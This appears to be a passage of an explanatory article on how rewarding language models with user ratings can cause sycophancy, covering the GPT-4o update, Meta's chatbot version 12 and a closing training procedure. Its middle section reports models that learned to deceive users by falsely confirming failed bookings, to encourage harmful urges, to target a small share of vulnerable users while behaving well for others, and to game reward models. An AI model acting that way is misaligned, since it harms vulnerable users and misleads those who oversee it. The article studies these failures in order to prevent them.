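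The same arithmetic can make a model more honest. If raters had chosen the correction in 55 of 100 comparisons, a *β* of 20 would have cut agreement from 20% to below 1%. To find out which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As the researchers drew more answers per question and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest, so a reward model that scores honest answers higher on most questions can still make a model less honest on about a third of them.

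Average scores can also mislead, because the effect of heavy training depends mostly on the few highest-scoring answers. If most flattering answers score badly but a handful score extremely well, light training will reduce flattery but heavy training will increase it.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worst when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, since someone with a false belief may reward an answer that agrees with it. If they are right, user feedback is especially prone to the bias, because users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

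As a remedy, the researchers derive a penalty to subtract from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 points would keep agreement at 20% however strong the pressure. This requires software that can detect when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees, and the model may learn to exploit the software's mistakes just as it learns to exploit the raters'.

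### How much of the problem comes from preferences

Models can also become sycophantic before they are trained on human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). At the end of that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

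This is compatible with the formula, which allows preference training to move sycophancy in either direction. The three models are also weak evidence about commercial assistants, because none of them was trained on thumbs ratings from a consumer product. Many of their example answers came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences may already have influenced the three models indirectly. Still, a company that stops using thumbs as a reward shouldn't expect sycophancy to disappear, and should measure it both before and after preference training.

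### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged rash decisions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

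Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1.0 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer another 0.4 points. The honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher after any one change, but after all three the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't catch the model's sycophancy, and none of its tests measured it. The standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update.

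By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an early trial phase for volunteers in some cases. Volunteers may be unusually enthusiastic, so their approval would be weak evidence that a model doesn't flatter users.

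Thumbs ratings probably contributed to the model's sycophancy in this case, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. OpenAI's account lists several causes and gives neither the reward weights nor the result of the same update without the thumbs signal. People often cite the case as proof that thumbs ratings make models sycophantic, which is a stronger conclusion than the account supports.

### Simulated users who reward harm

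Months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examined what could happen if user approval were the only reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the training made answers with positive feedback more likely and answers with negative feedback less likely.

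In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds. In another, the model tried to book a trip with software that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice, using background information about each user to distinguish them. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so the model earned the most reward by treating the two groups differently. This kind of harm is hard to find by sampling. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see two of these users on average and has a 13% chance of seeing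 none.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot remained about as harmful, but it scored better on public safety tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after the harmful training.

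These experiments show what can happen under unfavourable conditions. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harm, and companies normally combine user approval with other rewards. Later work found milder effects, such as Meta's assistant saying goodbye unnecessarily, or no clear effect, as when Anthropic tested its reward model on disempowering answers.

Other recent work makes the targeting more plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user directly before a question. The models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often than without the profile, although the researchers had not trained them on that user's feedback. Giving the models a conversation with a different person also raised the rate, so they may have been responding partly to personal material in general. Neither study shows a commercial assistant singling out vulnerable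 users, but both are reasons to test how an assistant treats different kinds of people.

### Version 12 of Meta's character chatbots

Meta released eight versions of the model behind its character chatbots between August 2024 and April 2025. Before each release, it used reward models to compare the new version's answers with the old one's. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the new answer scores higher, so 50% means no change. Nie and colleagues report separate win rates based on conversations with real users and on Meta's internal test conversations.

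Version 12's win rate jumped to 70.7% on the reward model for user traffic but fell to 43.7% on the internal one. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement depth, which measures how much active users use the chatbots, fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2%. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use the chatbots, barely changed. Training had apparently raised version 12's score on the user-traffic reward model in ways that users did not appreciate.

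Misleading thumbs ratings alone don't explain this failure, because Meta's main reward came from trained annotators' choices between answers. Any learned reward becomes unreliable when the model starts writing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model Meta trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on September's batch but only 57.2% on October's (guessing would give 50%). A newer version trained on the October batch reached 72.1%.

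Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. They also recommend keeping reward-model win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement began to rise again. But Meta had also changed its training data and its instructions to annotators, partly to reduce a surge in emojis, so the limits may not be the only reason engagement rose. The limits are based on one clear failure, and another company would have to find its own limits.

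Removing a bias from the reward isn't always enough to keep it out of the model's answers. In one experiment, researchers deleted every emoji from answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

The failure of version 12 and the four biases in user signals led Meta to stop using predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. It used them only to help rank candidate answers, the best of which then served as training examples. This puts a limit on how far a bias can spread in one round. If 1% of a model's answers contain a flattering goodbye and Meta picks one of four candidates, the share with a goodbye can rise to at most

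1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

even if the ranking always favours goodbyes. Further rounds can raise it again, but the team can check the results in between.

### A small weight and a larger one

Han and colleagues, another team at Meta, used user approval directly in training but limited its influence. They trained a reward model to predict heart reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). In an A/B test, they compared versions that weighted the heart reward at 0.1 and 0.3, and each version answered at least a million messages.

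| Change from the version without a heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of heart reactions | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval | +1% to +19% | +19% to +37% |
| Helpfulness score | −4% | −16% |
| Share of messages with "bye" | 0.72% → 2.0% | 0.72% → 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a rise of 28% means only 28 more per 100,000 messages, and it came with a 16% lower score for helpfulness. The researchers preferred the smaller weight of 0.1, which lowered helpfulness much less and did not produce the repeated goodbyes. But it still nearly tripled the share of messages with "bye", so 0.1 is not safe in itself. The effect of a weight also depends on how each reward is scaled, so other companies can't simply copy the number.

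The heart model was more useful for predicting how users would react to new versions. Across ten versions that Meta had not trained to win hearts, the heart model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Once a version has been trained on the score, the correlation is no longer a good reason to trust its score, because adding a goodbye can raise the score without improving the answer.

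The two Meta teams seem to disagree about whether user signals belong in the reward, but their methods overlap. Han and colleagues also had the model write four answers at a time and learn from the best one. They repeated this for about 10,000 steps, over which a small preference for goodbyes could grow.

### The sign of a rating and the content of a complaint

A thumbs-down shows only that a user disapproved, while a complaint such as "the formula skips the last row" also shows what to fix. Researchers disagree about whether to train on the content of feedback or only on its sign (positive or negative).

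Liu and colleagues took conversations in which users had complained and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the original requests. They gave it both the request and the complaint for one set of answers, and only the request for the other. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set. They also trained both models on the original answers, using only the sign of the feedback (positive or negative). The table gives the results for the WildChat conversations. Higher scores are better, and the two tests use different scales.

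| | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.1 | 26 | 3.1 | −19 |
| Sign only | 6.2 | 24 | 5.1 | 12 |
| New answers without the complaint | 6.4 | 28 | 5.8 | 52 |
| New answers with the complaint | 6.9 | 23 | 6.3 | 32 |

MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions people wrote for testing, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. Seeing the complaint helped on MT-Bench but hurt on WildBench. In the LMSYS conversations, it again hurt both models on WildBench and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. The sign alone also had mixed results. Its low scores do not show that signs are worthless, because the other two methods had the advantage of learning from a stronger model's answers.

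Liu and colleagues suggest that users' complaints often include wishes not in the original request. If a user asks for a chart and then wants a label on the vertical axis, the new answer includes the label from the start. A model trained on many such answers may learn to guess at unstated wishes, which is harmful when the request is already clear.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend offer another explanation in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, arguing that complaints are useful but automated judges fail to detect the improvement. They had two models revise 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, once with the complaint and once without. Including the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

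The researchers then asked a strong language model to judge which revision was better. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, and otherwise chose the unrepaired answer or called a tie. Revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, and the judge seemed to give these too much weight.

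In a second experiment, the researchers planted errors in good answers and varied how much the feedback revealed.

| Share of planted errors fixed | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86% | 49% |
| "Something is wrong" | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Even the bare sign helped, and each added detail helped more. This is the clearest evidence that the content of a complaint is useful, because the researchers knew what the errors were. For the real complaints, a language model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's, so the rise from 70% to 89% is uncertain.

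Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested a different question from Liu and colleagues. They showed that a complaint helps a model repair the answer the user complained about. They expect complaints to help in training too but did not test this. Training on a repair that suits one user can make a model worse for others. Before their experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that reflected personal wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left 47.9% of the complaints. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way, which may explain part of their mixed results. They also relied on an automated judge, which may have missed some improvements.

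A team that wants to use complaints should therefore filter out the personal ones and check directly whether the new answer fixes the fault, rather than only asking a judge which answer looks better.

### A procedure for using ratings in training

**Teams should first use ratings to find failures.** OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the experiments with planted errors show that knowing only this can help. The team behind the spreadsheet assistant could group its negative ratings by topic, notice that many concern formulas with dates, and write 200 test questions about dates. A biased sample is enough for this, because the team needs examples of the fault, not an estimate of how common it is. The team should also look for failures among answers with a thumbs-up, since users miss some errors.

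**Someone has to verify a complaint before it becomes a training example.** For a formula, the team can run the old and new versions on test data. For other answers, a reviewer should decide whether the complaint is correct and whether it would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The evidence for this step is fairly strong. More than half of real complaints would not have applied to everyone who asked the same question, and a few hundred complaints about correct refusals distorted the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained. Verification also offers some protection against users who rate dishonestly, for example to teach the model harmful behaviour.

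Reviewers' time is most valuable for building the test set. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of answers. When they tested reward models on a single annotator's verdicts, training seemed to bring almost no improvement. When they tested only on pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Models trained on single verdicts did about as well as those trained on unanimous ones, so a team can save money by collecting only one verdict per pair for the training data.

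**User approval should remain a minor part of the reward.** Han and colleagues' comparison supports this most directly, because increasing the weight on user approval brought more hearts but larger losses in helpfulness. OpenAI's account and Meta's decision to use signals only for ranking also support it. The team should train versions with several weights, including zero, and compare them on the verified test set. The comparison with zero shows what user approval adds, and OpenAI's account doesn't include it.

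The main reward needs checking as well, even if it comes from an AI judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so a typical set of instructions may do less harm.

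**The team should test for sycophancy before launch**, and the test has to include users who are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that making a model resist users can also make it reject valid objections. Suppose the old version accepts 10% of wrong objections and 90% of valid ones, while the new version accepts 5% of wrong objections and 60% of valid ones. The new version would pass a test that contains only wrong objections, even though it now rejects 40% of valid ones instead of 10%.

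Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a public test, SycoDrift, with 3,298 messages that include false, disputed and unverifiable claims. Its scoring accounts for whether agreement is appropriate. The team should run such tests with and without a user profile, and some profiles should describe people who are especially dependent or easily persuaded. The main reason is Williams and colleagues' results, since harm to 2% of users barely affects an average. The team should also test on conversations like those in the training data, because general tests missed much of the harm in their experiments.

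**Finally, the team needs to write down a stopping rule before training starts.** For example, it could stop if the win rate on the training reward model exceeds 65%, if the win rate on a second reward model with different training data falls below 50%, or if a guardrail metric crosses its limit. Version 12 would have met the first two conditions for stopping. The evidence for having a stopping rule is better than the evidence for these thresholds. A team can set its own thresholds by saving the model at several points during training and running a small live test of each saved version to see where a higher reward stops bringing better results.

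The rule should also cover cases where expert testers object but the metrics look good. OpenAI now allows such objections to block a launch. The team should ask the testers for examples and turn them into a new test, so that it can measure the behavior they object to. The team should also keep the previous version ready to run, because even OpenAI needed about a day to restore one.
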